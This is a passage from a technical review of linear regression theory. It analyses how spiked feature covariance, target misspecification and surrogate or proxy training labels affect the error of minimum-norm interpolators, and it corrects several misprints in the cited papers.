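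Alignment can do harm because an aligned target has more variance to predict, even though the minimum-norm interpolator learns coefficients best in directions where the data vary most. The comparison keeps the length of b constant, so the target's variance is α²τ² when b is orthogonal to the spike and α²τ²(1 + γ) when b = u.

Dividing the error by the target's variance removes this effect. Without label noise, the fit misses a fraction 1 − 1/c of the variance if b is at right angles to the spike, and c(c − 1)/(γ + c)² if b = u. The fraction is smaller for the aligned target at any positive γ. Label noise does not change the order, because it adds the same absolute error to both fits. Alignment therefore always reduces the error relative to the target's variance, but it reduces the absolute error only when γ > c(c − 2).

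*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies a two-layer linear network trained on noiseless labels from the same kind of spiked data. It reports that alignment between the spike and the target improves performance. For the minimum-norm fit, Theorem 1 shows that whether alignment helps depends on the strength of the spike, if performance means absolute squared error and b has constant length.

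A spike can also be visible in the data but too weak for alignment to reduce the absolute error. A spike becomes visible when the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the rest. Li and Sonthalia put this threshold at γ = (1 + √c)², where the spike part of the data matrix is as large as the bulk part. The standard threshold in random matrix theory is lower, at γ = √c. With this lower threshold and c = 10, a spike is visible once γ passes about 3.2, but alignment reduces the absolute error only when γ is above 80. For c below about 2.6 the order reverses, and alignment can reduce the error before the spike is visible. Li and Sonthalia reach the same qualitative conclusion with their higher threshold, but the order changes at c ≈ 4.2.

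### How a stronger spike can increase the error

Li and Sonthalia also let c grow without limit. They call overfitting benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For a well-specified target with b = u, the outcome depends on how fast γ grows with c:

| Growth of γ | Limit of the excess risk | Type of overfitting |
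|---|---|---|
| constant | α²τ²(1 + γ) | tempered |
| grows, but more slowly than c² | infinite | catastrophic |
| φc², for a constant φ | α²τ²/φ | tempered |
| grows faster than c² | 0 | benign |

As the spike gets stronger, overfitting goes from tempered to catastrophic, back to tempered, and finally to benign. Li and Sonthalia find the catastrophic stage surprising, because a stronger spike should make the problem less noisy. The next table shows the case c = 100, with α = τ = 1, b = u and no label noise.

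| γ | Fraction of the coefficient recovered | Excess risk | Share of the target's variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 82% |
| 98 | 0.50 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.0001% |

The fitted coefficient improves at every step, but at first the spike's variance grows faster than the squared error in the coefficient falls, so their product rises. At γ = 98 the fitted coefficient along the spike is half its correct size, and this error adds 99 times as much to the risk as the same error would in a bulk direction. The risk peaks at α²τ²c/4 when γ = c − 2. Beyond that, the coefficient error falls fast enough to reduce the risk.

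"Catastrophic" makes the fit sound worse than it is. At γ = 98, always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 99, about four times that of the fit. The share of the variance that the fit misses falls throughout, and it is highest in the first stage, which is classified as tempered. The classification is based on absolute error in units of the bulk variance, and the target itself grows without limit in those units.

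It also matters why c grows. If a developer trains on fewer examples from the same source, γ stays constant and overfitting is tempered. The risk then rises towards the variance of the target as the model learns less and less. If c is large because there are many features that share one common factor, γ can be very large too. Li and Sonthalia cover this case by setting θ² = dτ², so that the spike has as much total variance as the whole bulk. Above c = 1 the excess risk is then

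σ²/(c − 1) + α²τ²(1 − 1/c)(1 − (bᵀu)²).

Alignment now always helps. Overfitting is benign if b = u. Otherwise it is tempered, because the fit still misses most of any component of b outside the spike.

Li and Sonthalia tested whether a ridge penalty prevents the catastrophic growth. With γ = c, they tried penalties of 0, 1, c, c² and dc, and the growth persisted in every case. This is unsurprising, since a positive penalty shortens a fit that is already too short along the spike. Lengthening the fit works better, as it did for proxies that understate the true coefficients. For b = u and no label noise, multiplying the finished fit by the best constant lowers the excess risk to

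α²τ²(1 + γ)(c − 1)/(γ² + 2γ + c).

At c = 100 and γ = 98, the best constant is 1.98 and the risk drops from 25 to 0.99. The training labels are the right ones here, so a developer can choose the constant on held-out examples. The gain is smaller for weaker spikes. At γ = 10, the risk drops from 9.0 to about 5, because individual fits scatter a lot in the bulk directions and lengthening the fits amplifies that scatter too.

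### The unfittable part as label noise

Now let α_Z and α_A differ. Without label noise, the target can be written as

α_A xᵀb + (α_Z − α_A)zᵀb.

A linear model can fit the first part. The second depends on the size of the spike, which the model does not observe. The only useful evidence is uᵀx, the sum of the spike's size, with variance θ², and the bulk's component along u, with variance τ². The best linear estimate of the spike's size is uᵀx multiplied by θ²/(θ² + τ²), and it leaves a variance of θ²τ²/(θ² + τ²) unexplained. The part of the target that no linear model can fit therefore has variance

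s² = (α_Z − α_A)²(bᵀu)² θ²τ²/(θ² + τ²).

If the features are Gaussian, this remainder is independent of x. Like any component that the model cannot observe, it then raises the label noise to σ² + s² in training and adds s² to the error on new data. Below c = 1, the excess risk is therefore

(σ² + s²)c/(1 − c) + s² = σ²c/(1 − c) + s²/(1 − c),

which is the first half of Theorem 2. Li and Sonthalia prove it without assuming a Gaussian bulk, as long as the distribution of the bulk looks the same from every direction.

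In the Gaussian case, the derivation shows that the target is a linear function of x with changed coefficients, plus independent noise. The linear model fails to fit it because x lacks some information, and a more flexible model trained on the same features could do no better. This qualifies the account by Li and Sonthalia, who describe misspecified targets as nonlinear functions of x and offer their data model as a simple stand-in for them. A more flexible model could reduce the error if the target were truly nonlinear.

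This hidden part alone is enough to produce double descent. With α_Z = 2, α_A = 1, b = u, τ² = 1, γ = 4 and no label noise, s² = 0.8. The excess risk is 0.8 with unlimited data, 1.6 at c = 0.5, 8 at c = 0.9 and infinite at c = 1. It then falls to about 2.5 near c = 2 before rising towards 17, the variance of the target. Rocks and Mehta found the same effect with noiseless labels from an S-shaped curve. The peak disappears if α_Z = 1, because the target is then well-specified and the excess risk is zero up to c = 1. It also disappears if b is orthogonal to the spike, because zᵀb is then zero and the label depends only on the bulk.

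Above c = 1, Theorem 2 is less easy to read. With Δ = α_Z − α_A/c, the excess risk is

σ²/(c − 1) + α_A²τ²(1 − 1/c) + τ²(bᵀu)²Δ² · γ/(γ + c) · [c(γ + c²)/((c − 1)(γ + c)) − 2α_A/Δ].

The noise argument leads to the same result. Apply Theorem 1 to the best linear approximation of the target, use σ² + s² as the label noise, and add s² for the error on new data. When the spike is very strong, as with θ² = dτ², the result simplifies to

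σ²/(c − 1) + α_A²τ²(1 − 1/c)(1 − (bᵀu)²) + s²c/(c − 1),

where s² is now (α_Z − α_A)²(bᵀu)²τ².

This form shows how alignment changes the error when the target is misspecified. Turning b from a bulk direction to the spike removes an error of α_A²τ²(1 − 1/c), because the model can learn the coefficient along a strong spike almost perfectly. It also adds an error of (α_Z − α_A)²τ²c/(c − 1) from the hidden part. Alignment therefore lowers the total error if the ratio α_Z/α_A lies between 1/c and 2 − 1/c. The upper limit exists because any difference between the two weights creates noise, whichever is larger. Li and Sonthalia call this limit surprising, since one might expect alignment to help more when the target depends more on the spike.

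For weaker spikes, alignment helps if α_Z/α_A lies between

1/c and (3c² − γ + 2cγ − 2c)/(c(c² + γ)).

At the lower limit, α_Z = α_A/c, the alignment of b makes no difference. A minimum-norm fit to the bulk alone recovers on average a fraction 1/c of its coefficients, so at this limit it already predicts the spike part correctly. The next table gives the helpful range of α_Z/α_A for two strengths of the spike.

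| c | γ = c | θ² = dτ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 to 1.17 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 0.20 to 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.05 to 1.95 |

With a very strong spike, the range widens towards 0 to 2 as c grows. If γ = c, the range instead shrinks as c grows, and from c = 3 on it excludes a ratio of 1, the well-specified case. Alignment can therefore help with a misspecified target when it would not help with a well-specified one. For example, at c = 5 and γ = 5, alignment helps if the spike has half the weight of the bulk, but not if the weights are equal.

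For γ = c, both the preprint and the conference version of the paper mistakenly give the range where alignment helps at a ratio of 2 as c between 2 and (9 + √57)/2, which is about 8.27. The formula gives that range for a ratio of 1/2, which is also the ratio that Li and Sonthalia plot (α_Z = 1, α_A = 2). At a ratio of 2 and γ = c, alignment never helps.

When α_A = 0, the label depends only on the spike, and the bulk is pure measurement error in the features. With a very strong spike and no label noise, the excess risk for c > 1 is α_Z²τ²(bᵀu)²c/(c − 1). This is twice the floor s² at c = 2 and approaches the floor as c grows. Extra features help because they spread the error caused by the hidden part over more directions, just as they do with ordinary label noise.

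### Why misspecification rules out benign overfitting

The excess risk of a misspecified target is at least s², however many examples or features there are. Li and Sonthalia subtract only the label noise ε, so s² remains and the limit cannot be zero if b has any component along the spike. If b has no such component, the fit misses the bulk coefficients and the limit is α_A²τ². As the spike grows, overfitting changes from tempered to catastrophic, then becomes tempered again and stays so. For b = u and γ growing faster than c², the excess risk tends to (α_Z − α_A)²τ².

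That limit is exactly s², so the fit becomes as good as any linear model's can be. The remaining error would be there even if the model had not fitted any noise, so overfitting is not its cause. If a developer measured the error against the best linear predictor, this case would count as benign. To get below s², the developer needs a measurement that separates the spike from the bulk. For the video site, this could be an independent measure of how much each person watches in general.

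### Tests on neural networks

Li and Sonthalia also tested whether alignment has similar effects in a nonlinear model. They trained three-layer networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, on 500 examples with 750 features, so c = 1.5. The hidden layers had 1,000 units, and the networks were trained for 100 passes of full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001. The spike had θ² = dτ². They varied the angle between b and u and averaged the error over 50 trials at each setting.

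According to the paper's text, alignment increased the error at α_Z = 0.1, reduced it at α_Z = 1 and increased it again at α_Z = 10. This agrees with the linear theory if α_A = 1, since alignment then helps at c = 1.5 when α_Z is between 0.67 and 1.33. According to the captions in the conference version, however, alignment helps at 0.1, has mixed effects at 1 and hurts at 4. Only the harm at large α_Z appears in both accounts, so it is unclear whether alignment also hurts below the lower limit of the range, as the theory predicts.

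Even the agreement at large α_Z is weak evidence for the theory. The theory assumes that the model fits every training label, and 100 steps at a low learning rate may fall well short of that. The spike is so strong that a small shortfall matters. At α_Z = 10, an aligned target has a variance of about 75,000τ². The theory predicts that the hidden part adds about 243τ² to the error, but underestimating the spike coefficient by about 6% would add as much. At α_Z = 1, the predicted benefit of alignment is only τ²/3, and an underestimate of about 2% would cancel it.

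Li and Sonthalia also trained the same kind of network for 1,000 passes on MNIST images with an artificial spike added, using the images as the bulk and setting α_Z and α_A each to 1 or 4. They report a similar pattern. The labels were still synthetic, computed from the spike and the images by the formula for y. The pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so unlike the bulk in the theory they do not have mean zero, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The tests make it plausible that the effect of alignment in neural networks also depends on the two weights, but they do not confirm the theory's limits for α_Z/α_A.

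## When training and true targets weight the main data direction differently

In the previous section, the same two weights produced both the training labels and the true target. Li and Sonthalia also let the weights differ, which introduces a proxy into the spiked-data model. The training labels still follow α_Z zᵀb + α_A aᵀb + ε, but the error now refers to a true target

α̃_Z zᵀb + α̃_A aᵀb,

with the same vector b and its own weights. On the video site, the labels might be minutes watched and the true target enjoyment. Minutes watched may give the spike, heavy viewing in general, twice the weight that it has in enjoyment, even if both depend equally on a viewer's particular tastes.

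By the usual definitions this is concept shift, because the inputs keep their distribution and only their relation to the labels changes. That relation would change even for a model that could see z and a separately. Patil and colleagues call this "regression shift", and Li and Sonthalia call it covariate shift. Li and Sonthalia's general theorem also allows new input variances θ̃² and τ̃², which is covariate shift proper if the target is well-specified. The rest of this section keeps the variances fixed.

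### Which weights enter which term

The error still splits into bias, variance, data noise and target alignment, in Li and Sonthalia's sense of these words. The formulas become shorter with a symbol for the spike weight that the fit recovers on average:

g = (γα_Z + α_A)/(γ + 1) for c below 1,

g = (γα_Z + α_A)/(γ + c) for c above 1.

The training weight of the bulk appears in g because the model sees only the sum of spike and bulk along u. In the limit of large d and n, the bias is

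θ²(bᵀu)²(α̃_Z − g)².

It contains both training weights and the true spike weight. The variance for c above 1 is

τ²[α_A²/c + (bᵀu)²(α_Z − α_A/c)² · cγ/((c − 1)(γ + c))] + σ²/(c − 1),

and for c below 1 it is

τ²[α_A² + (bᵀu)²(2α_A(α_Z − α_A)γ/(1 + γ) + (α_Z − α_A)²γ(γ + c)/((1 − c)(1 + γ)²))] + σ²c/(1 − c).

Both versions contain only training weights, since the variance is τ² times the squared length of the fitted vector, which does not depend on what the developer really wants to predict. The data noise, α̃_A²τ², contains only the true bulk weight. The target-alignment term is

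−2α̃_Aτ²[(bᵀu)²g + (1 − (bᵀu)²)α_A/c],

with α_A in place of α_A/c when c is below 1. It contains both training weights and the true bulk weight. The true spike weight therefore affects the error only through the bias.

The formula for the bias below c = 1 contains a misprint in both the preprint and the conference version. The theorem as stated in the appendix has

α̃_Z − α_Z + (α_Z − α_A) + τ²/(θ² + τ²)

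inside the square, where the last plus sign should be a multiplication. The derivation later in the same appendix has the product. The printed sum cannot be right, because it gives a positive bias for a well-specified target without shift or label noise, which the model learns perfectly below c = 1.

### A wrong spike weight

Theorem 4 covers the very strong spike, θ² = dτ². If α_Z and α̃_Z differ, the excess risk is infinite for every c ≠ 1 (the theorem excludes c = 1). The model learns the training weight α_Z almost exactly, so the bias is about dτ²(bᵀu)²(α̃_Z − α_Z)², which grows in proportion to the number of features. The theorem should also require bᵀu ≠ 0, since the spike weights have no effect if b is orthogonal to the spike. The summary table in the conference version includes this condition, but the same entry in the preprint appears to give the opposite, b ⊥ u.

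Theorem 3 gives a similar result for θ² = γτ² as c goes to infinity. Overfitting is catastrophic if the spike weights differ, bᵀu ≠ 0, and γ grows with c at any rate. Without the shift, a sufficiently strong spike prevented this, but now a stronger spike increases the error. The next table shows this increase for c = 4, b = u, τ² = 1 and no label noise, with spike and bulk weights of (1, 1) in the proxy and (0.5, 1) in the true target.

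| γ | Excess risk, trained on the proxy | Excess risk, trained on the true target | Share of the true target's variance missed by the proxy fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 100 | 22.2 | 0.36 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 247 | 0.34 | 98% |

As before, "catastrophic" refers to absolute error, which grows along with the target's variance. For b = u and a very strong spike, the ratio of the error to that variance tends to (α_Z/α̃_Z − 1)². If the proxy overstates the spike weight by 10%, the absolute error still diverges, but it is only about 1% of the target's variance. The fit becomes worse than always predicting zero if the proxy more than doubles the spike weight, which is again the threshold κcosθ = 1/2.

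The first row of the table breaks the pattern because the proxy gives the lower error, and it points to a gap in Theorem 3. If γ = c, the recovered weight g tends to α_Z/2 as c grows, because the fit halves the spike coefficient. If the true weight is also α_Z/2, the bias tends to zero instead of infinity. With the weights in the table, the excess risk of the proxy fit then tends to 0.5, so overfitting is tempered, whereas training on the true target is catastrophic in the same limit. At c = γ = 100, the excess risk is 0.50 with the proxy and 6.6 with the true target. More generally, if γ = φc, the bias vanishes when α̃_Z = α_Zφ/(1 + φ). The appendix proof that the bias diverges whenever the spike weights differ omits the case where the two parts inside the square cancel.

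A second exception occurs when the true target does not depend on the spike (α̃_Z = 0) and γ grows slowly, for example as √c. The fit then shrinks the unwanted spike coefficient faster than the spike's variance grows. If γ grows faster than c, there are no exceptions, because the fit recovers α_Z in full and nothing offsets the difference between α_Z and α̃_Z.

### A wrong bulk weight

An error in the bulk weight can be much less harmful. With θ² = dτ², α_Z = α̃_Z, b = u and no label noise, the terms add up to

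τ²[(α_Z − α̃_A)² + (α_Z − α_A)²/(c − 1)] for c above 1.

The first part is the variance in the true target that no linear model can predict. It is zero if the true target is well-specified (α̃_A = α̃_Z). The second part comes from the training labels. It is the label-noise term σ²/(c − 1) with σ² replaced by (α_Z − α_A)²τ², and it tends to zero as c grows. Overfitting is therefore benign when α_Z = α̃_Z = α̃_A, even if the training labels have the wrong α_A. For example, if α_Z = α̃_Z = α̃_A = 1, α_A = 3 and τ² = 1, the excess risk is 4 at c = 2, 0.4 at c = 11 and 0.04 at c = 101.

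This works because a very strong spike makes up almost all of the input along u. The best linear coefficient for the proxy is then nearly α_Z, whatever α_A is, so the proxy gap vanishes. The remaining effect of the wrong bulk weight acts as label noise, which extra features dilute. The result depends on b = u. If b has a component outside the spike, the fit loses most of that component as c grows, and overfitting is tempered.

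Li and Sonthalia point out this return of benign overfitting for θ² = dτ². According to Theorem 3 and the summary table, it cannot happen under any shift when θ² = γτ², but this contradicts their general formula. Under that formula, if γ grows faster than c², with b = u and α_Z = α̃_Z, the excess risk tends to τ²(α_Z − α̃_A)², which is again zero when the true target is well-specified. With the weights from the last example, the excess risk is already about 0.05 at c = 100 and γ = 1,000,000. The error probably comes from the list of limits in the appendix, which has α_A² where the data-noise term requires α̃_A².

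### A better target that depends on the amount of data

The first row of the table above, with γ = 4, deserves a closer look. The proxy has weights (1, 1), the true target has (0.5, 1), b = u, τ² = 1 and there is no label noise. The general formula gives these terms at two aspect ratios:

| Term | c = 0.5, proxy | c = 0.5, true target | c = 4, proxy | c = 4, true target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
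| Variance | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.625 | 0.292 |
| Data noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target alignment | −2.00 | −1.20 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Excess risk | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.4375 | 0.604 |

With two examples per feature, training on the true target is better. With one example for every four features, the proxy is better. (The misprinted bias formula would give the proxy 0.36 at c = 0.5, so a reader who used it would also get the ranking wrong there.)

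It is tempting to conclude that the true target is better with plenty of data and the proxy with little. The full curve is more complicated. Here it is for a model with 1,000 features:

| Examples | c | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,250 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 750 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
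| 500 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 375 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.72 | 1.05 |

The ranking changes three times, at c = 4/5, 4/3 and 8/3. The proxy is better with between 750 and 1,250 examples and with fewer than 375.

The effect has two separate causes, scale and noise. The best linear coefficient is (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.6 for the true target and 1 for the proxy, so apart from noise, the fit to the true labels is 0.6 times the fit to the proxy labels. The true target is also misspecified, and its hidden part, with variance 0.2, acts as label noise. The proxy is well-specified and has no noise.

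Around c = 1, only the noise matters. Below c = 1 there is no shrinkage, so the model trained on the proxy learns it exactly and has an error of 1.00 at every sample size. The true-target fit has an error of 0.2/(1 − c), which reaches 1.00 at c = 0.8 and goes to infinity as c approaches 1.

Shrinkage matters when data are scarce. At c = 4, each fit recovers only 62.5% of its best linear coefficient. This puts the proxy fit at 0.625, close to the true target's best value of 0.6, and the true-target fit at 0.375. The equal bias terms in the earlier table don't show this difference, because they measure distance from the spike weight of 0.5, halfway between the two fits. Of the proxy's 0.167 advantage at c = 4, shrinkage accounts for 0.100 and the hidden noise for 0.067.

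Nguyen and colleagues warn that misspecification and distribution shift can produce similar error curves. This example contains both, and a developer who saw only the two errors at c = 0.5 and c = 4 could not tell misspecification from distribution shift.

Testing on held-out proxy labels would also be misleading. As the number of examples grows from 250 to 2,000, the excess risk on the proxy labels falls from 0.94 to zero, while the true error rises from 0.44 to 1.00.

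### What the example depends on

Shrinkage offsets the proxy's error in the spike weight only when the proxy overstates that weight. If the true weight is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the proxy understates it and shrinkage widens the gap. At c = 4, the true error is then 3.44 when training on the proxy and 2.10 when training on the true target. Near c = 1, the proxy still gives the lower error because its advantage there comes from noise.

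The spike must also be weak enough for the fit to shrink it. At c = 4, the proxy does better only for γ below about 6.2. With a stronger spike, the last change in ranking occurs at a larger c, rising from 2.67 at γ = 4 to about 51 at γ = 100.

The lack of a ridge penalty explains the proxy's advantage around c = 1 but not at c = 4. The limit formula of Patil and colleagues gives the errors when the developer tunes a penalty of zero or more for each kind of label, using held-out labels of the same kind. The proxy fit does best with no penalty because its labels have no noise. A penalty lowers the error of the true-target fit at c = 1 from infinity to 0.33. With this tuning, the true target is better below c ≈ 2.7 and the proxy is better above it. At c = 4, a positive penalty does not help the true-target fit, and even a negative one lowers its error only from 0.604 to 0.594.

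Directly lengthening the fit helps more. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) reports that this can reduce the test error of minimum-norm fits when the features differ greatly in variance. In the example at c = 4, multiplying the true-target fit by the best constant, 1.32, lowers its error from 0.604 to 0.518. This is still higher than the proxy's error of 0.4375 because lengthening the fit cannot remove the hidden noise.

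Training on the proxy can give a lower error even when the proxy is the noisier target. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the proxy weights are (1.5, 1), so the proxy now has the hidden noise. At c = 0.5, the true target gives an error of zero and the proxy 1.00. At c = 4, the true target gives 0.94 and the proxy 0.60. The ranking now changes only once, at c = 8/3, and shrinkage is the only cause. The best linear coefficient for this proxy is 1.4, so training on it amounts to inflating the true-target fit by 1.4 and adding noise. A developer who has the true labels can do better by inflating the fit directly. At c = 4, the best constant is 1.43, which gives an error of 0.54.

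In this example, equal label noise in both targets adds the same amount to both errors, so without a penalty it does not change the ranking. The angle between b and the spike affects the size of the difference between the errors, which is proportional to (bᵀu)², but not the sample sizes at which the ranking changes.

The comparison also assumes the same number of proxy and true labels, although true labels are usually harder to get. In the original example, a developer who uses no penalty needs about 1,840 true labels to match the error from 250 proxy labels. With a tuned penalty, about 500 are enough.

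## Training on another model's labels without regularisation

In the spiked data, a proxy that overstated the weight of the spike could give lower true error than the true target, because the minimum-norm fit shrank much of the overstatement. Ildiz and colleagues ask more generally which linear model a developer should take the training labels from to get the lowest true error. Their setting is knowledge distillation, where one model, the student, is trained on labels produced by another, the teacher. They call the teacher a surrogate and let its coefficients β_p take any values. The true target is well-specified, the inputs are Gaussian, and the student is the minimum-norm interpolator with more features than examples.

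The best surrogate usually differs from the true target by exaggerating the effects of features that vary a lot and understating the effects of features that vary little. Constructing it requires knowing the true coefficients, so the result does not give a developer a way to obtain ideal labels.

### The error of a student trained on surrogate labels

Choose the axes so that the features are uncorrelated, and let a_i be the variance of feature i. Write p_i for its coefficient in the surrogate, t_i for its coefficient in the true target, and ∑ for a sum over all d features. The student's shrinkage depends on the effective penalty μ from the section on ridge regression, which Ildiz and colleagues write as τ. Without a ridge penalty, the equation for μ becomes

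∑ a_i/(a_i + μ) = n.

As before, each term h_i = a_i/(a_i + μ) is the fraction of coefficient i that the student recovers on average. The fractions add up to n because the training inputs span n dimensions. The formula also needs

Ω = (1/n) ∑ h_i²,

which is an average of the recovered fractions, weighted by the fractions themselves. The excess risk is then

∑ a_i(h_i p_i − t_i)² + Ω/(1 − Ω) · [σ² + ∑ a_i(1 − h_i)²p_i²].

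The sum before the plus sign is the squared distance between the average fit and the true coefficients. The rest is scatter around the average fit. The square bracket contains the label noise and the part of the surrogate's signal that the average fit misses, which acts like additional noise. The factor Ω/(1 − Ω) converts noise in the labels into error. For features of equal variance, Ω is 1/c and the factor is 1/(c − 1).

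Ildiz and colleagues expand the squared distance further, into

∑ a_i h_i²(p_i − t_i)² + ∑ a_i(1 − h_i)²t_i² − 2∑ a_i h_i(1 − h_i)t_i(p_i − t_i).

These terms are the part of the proxy gap that the student learns, the shrinkage error it would have with true labels, and a cross term. The cross term lowers the risk wherever the surrogate overstates a coefficient. The four-term split at the start of the report divides the same error differently because it counts the whole proxy gap and measures shrinkage from the proxy's coefficients. The total agrees with the limit Patil and colleagues derive for ridge regression when the penalty is zero.

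For finite samples, Ildiz and colleagues prove that the risk differs from the formula by more than ε with probability at most C·d·exp(−dε⁴/C), where C is a constant. This guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes. For ε = 0.1, even with C = 1, the bound would fall below 1 only when d, the number of features, exceeds about 117,000. In their simulations, however, the measured errors are already close to the formula with 500 features.

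### The best surrogate, feature by feature

The risk is a sum over features, so each p_i can be chosen separately. With v = Ω/(1 − Ω), feature i contributes

a_i[(h_i p_i − t_i)² + v(1 − h_i)²p_i²].

The average error disappears at p_i = t_i/h_i, an exaggeration that exactly offsets the shrinkage. The scatter is smallest at p_i = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

p_i = t_i · h_i/(h_i² + v(1 − h_i)²).

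The gain, the factor that multiplies t_i, is above 1 if h_i > Ω and below 1 if h_i < Ω. The best surrogate therefore exaggerates a feature when the student recovers more of it than the weighted average. The gains depend on the variances and the number of examples, but not on the true coefficients or the label noise.

The gain rises with feature strength from close to zero for the weakest features to a maximum of (1 + 1/√Ω)/2 at h_i = √Ω, then falls towards 1 for the strongest, which the student learns almost fully anyway. For the last spiked example, with c = 4 and γ = 4, the formula gives a gain of 1.43 along the spike, which is also the constant by which a developer should have multiplied the true-target fit.

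Ildiz and colleagues also consider a cruder surrogate, a mask, which keeps the true coefficients of some features and sets the others to zero. Keeping feature i adds a_i t_i²(1 − h_i)²/(1 − Ω) to the excess risk, and deleting it adds a_i t_i². The best mask therefore deletes a feature if (1 − h_i)² > 1 − Ω. This condition is stricter than h_i < Ω, so the mask keeps some features that the best surrogate would shrink.

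### An example with strong and weak features

Suppose that half of the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.1, that there are twice as many features as examples, and that the labels have no noise. All true coefficients are equal, and their squares add up to 1. The equation for μ is then

1/(1 + μ) + 0.1/(0.1 + μ) = 1,

which gives μ = √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The student recovers 76% of the strong coefficients and 24% of the weak ones, and Ω is 0.635. The best surrogate multiplies the strong coefficients by 1.12 and the weak ones by 0.23. The next table splits the excess risk by the part of the labels that causes it.

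| Labels | Strong part: average error | Strong part: scatter | Weak part: average error | Weak part: scatter | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| Weak features deleted | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Best surrogate | 0.011 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.121 |

The weak features account for only 0.05 of the true target's 0.55 variance, yet they cause half of the error when the student trains on true labels. The student misses most of their contribution to the labels and fits it as noise. Deleting them raises their average error from 0.029 to 0.050 but removes all the scatter they cause. Exaggerating the strong features brings a much smaller gain, because it lowers their average error by 0.018 but raises their scatter by 0.013.

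The benefit depends on the number of examples:

| c | Gain, strong features | Gain, weak features | Risk, true labels | Risk, weak features deleted | Risk, best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.373 | 0.358 | 0.355 |

At c = 1.25 the student has enough examples to learn something useful about the weak features, so deleting those features increases the error. At c = 5 deleting them helps again, but most of the error comes from strong features that the student cannot learn from so few examples, and no surrogate can reduce that part much.

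### When the true labels are best

If all features have the same variance, the student recovers the same fraction of every coefficient. That fraction equals Ω, so every gain is 1 and the best surrogate is the true target. Ildiz and colleagues prove that the true target is the best surrogate only when the variances are equal.

The reason is geometric. Without label noise, the student's fit is the projection of β_p onto the span of the training inputs. Its distance from β* has two parts, which are at right angles to each other: the difference between β_p and β* inside the span, and the part of β* outside it. For features of variance one, the expected excess risk is therefore

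(1/c)‖β_p − β*‖² + (1 − 1/c)‖β*‖².

This is a weighted average of the surrogate's own error and the error of always predicting zero. Any difference between β_p and β* raises it. An unregularised student can therefore beat its teacher in this setting only if the teacher is worse than always predicting zero. When variances differ, the two parts are no longer orthogonal under the weights that the excess risk uses, so a cross term remains, and a suitable surrogate can make that term lower the excess risk.

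With more examples than features, there is no shrinkage for the surrogate to offset. The student's excess risk is the proxy gap plus σ²c/(1 − c), so the best surrogate is again the true target.

That conclusion assumes that surrogate labels are as noisy as true ones, as they are in the model of Ildiz and colleagues. In practice a teacher's predictions contain no random noise, although its coefficients may be wrong. The teacher's labels are therefore better than the true ones whenever the proxy gap is below σ²c/(1 − c). This is why the proxy in the spiked data could give a lower error than the true target just below c = 1, where the hidden part of the true target acted as noise. The advantage can be larger above c = 1. In the example with strong and weak features at c = 2, noise in the true labels adds 1.74σ² to the error, and a student trained on a teacher's noise-free labels avoids this.

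The formula for the best surrogate's gains carries over to ridge regression once the equation for μ includes the penalty, but the statement about equal variances does not, although Ildiz and colleagues say that the results carry over directly. When the variances are equal, a penalty lowers the recovered fraction h below 1/c, so Ω, now equal to ch², falls below h and every gain is above 1. For instance, with one training example per feature, noise as strong as the signal, and the penalty that is best for the true labels, the best surrogate multiplies all coefficients by 1.81. This lowers the excess risk from 0.62 to 0.48 in units of ‖β*‖², because it strengthens the signal in the labels without strengthening the noise.

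### The best surrogate requires the answer

A developer can calculate the gains from the inputs alone, but cannot apply them without knowing β*. In the example at c = 2, the developer would have to multiply the strong features' contribution to each label by 1.12 and the weak features' contribution by 0.23, but a true label gives only the sum of the two contributions.

In general, no method that uses only the true labels can match this improvement. Suppose the true coefficients are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, and the labels have no noise. The minimum-norm fit is then the average of all coefficient vectors consistent with the labels, weighted by their probability, so no other method that uses only these labels has a lower expected error. If the squared coefficients again add up to about 1, that error is 0.158, as in the example. The drop to 0.121 therefore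 comes entirely from information about β* in the surrogate's labels. Someone with that information would not need the student, because the best surrogate itself has an error of only 0.037 on the true target, less than a third of its student's.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, find a related limit for ridge regression when a developer has a teacher and new inputs but no labels. A student that learns only from the teacher's predictions can do better than the teacher or much worse. The best weighted combination of the two models beats the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. However, the best weight cannot be found from the teacher's predictions and the unlabelled inputs alone, because it depends on how the errors of the two models are related, and measuring errors takes true labels. A small labelled sample is enough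 to estimate the weight, which is a single number and so far easier to estimate than the d coefficients of the best surrogate.

### The claimed equivalence with covariate shift

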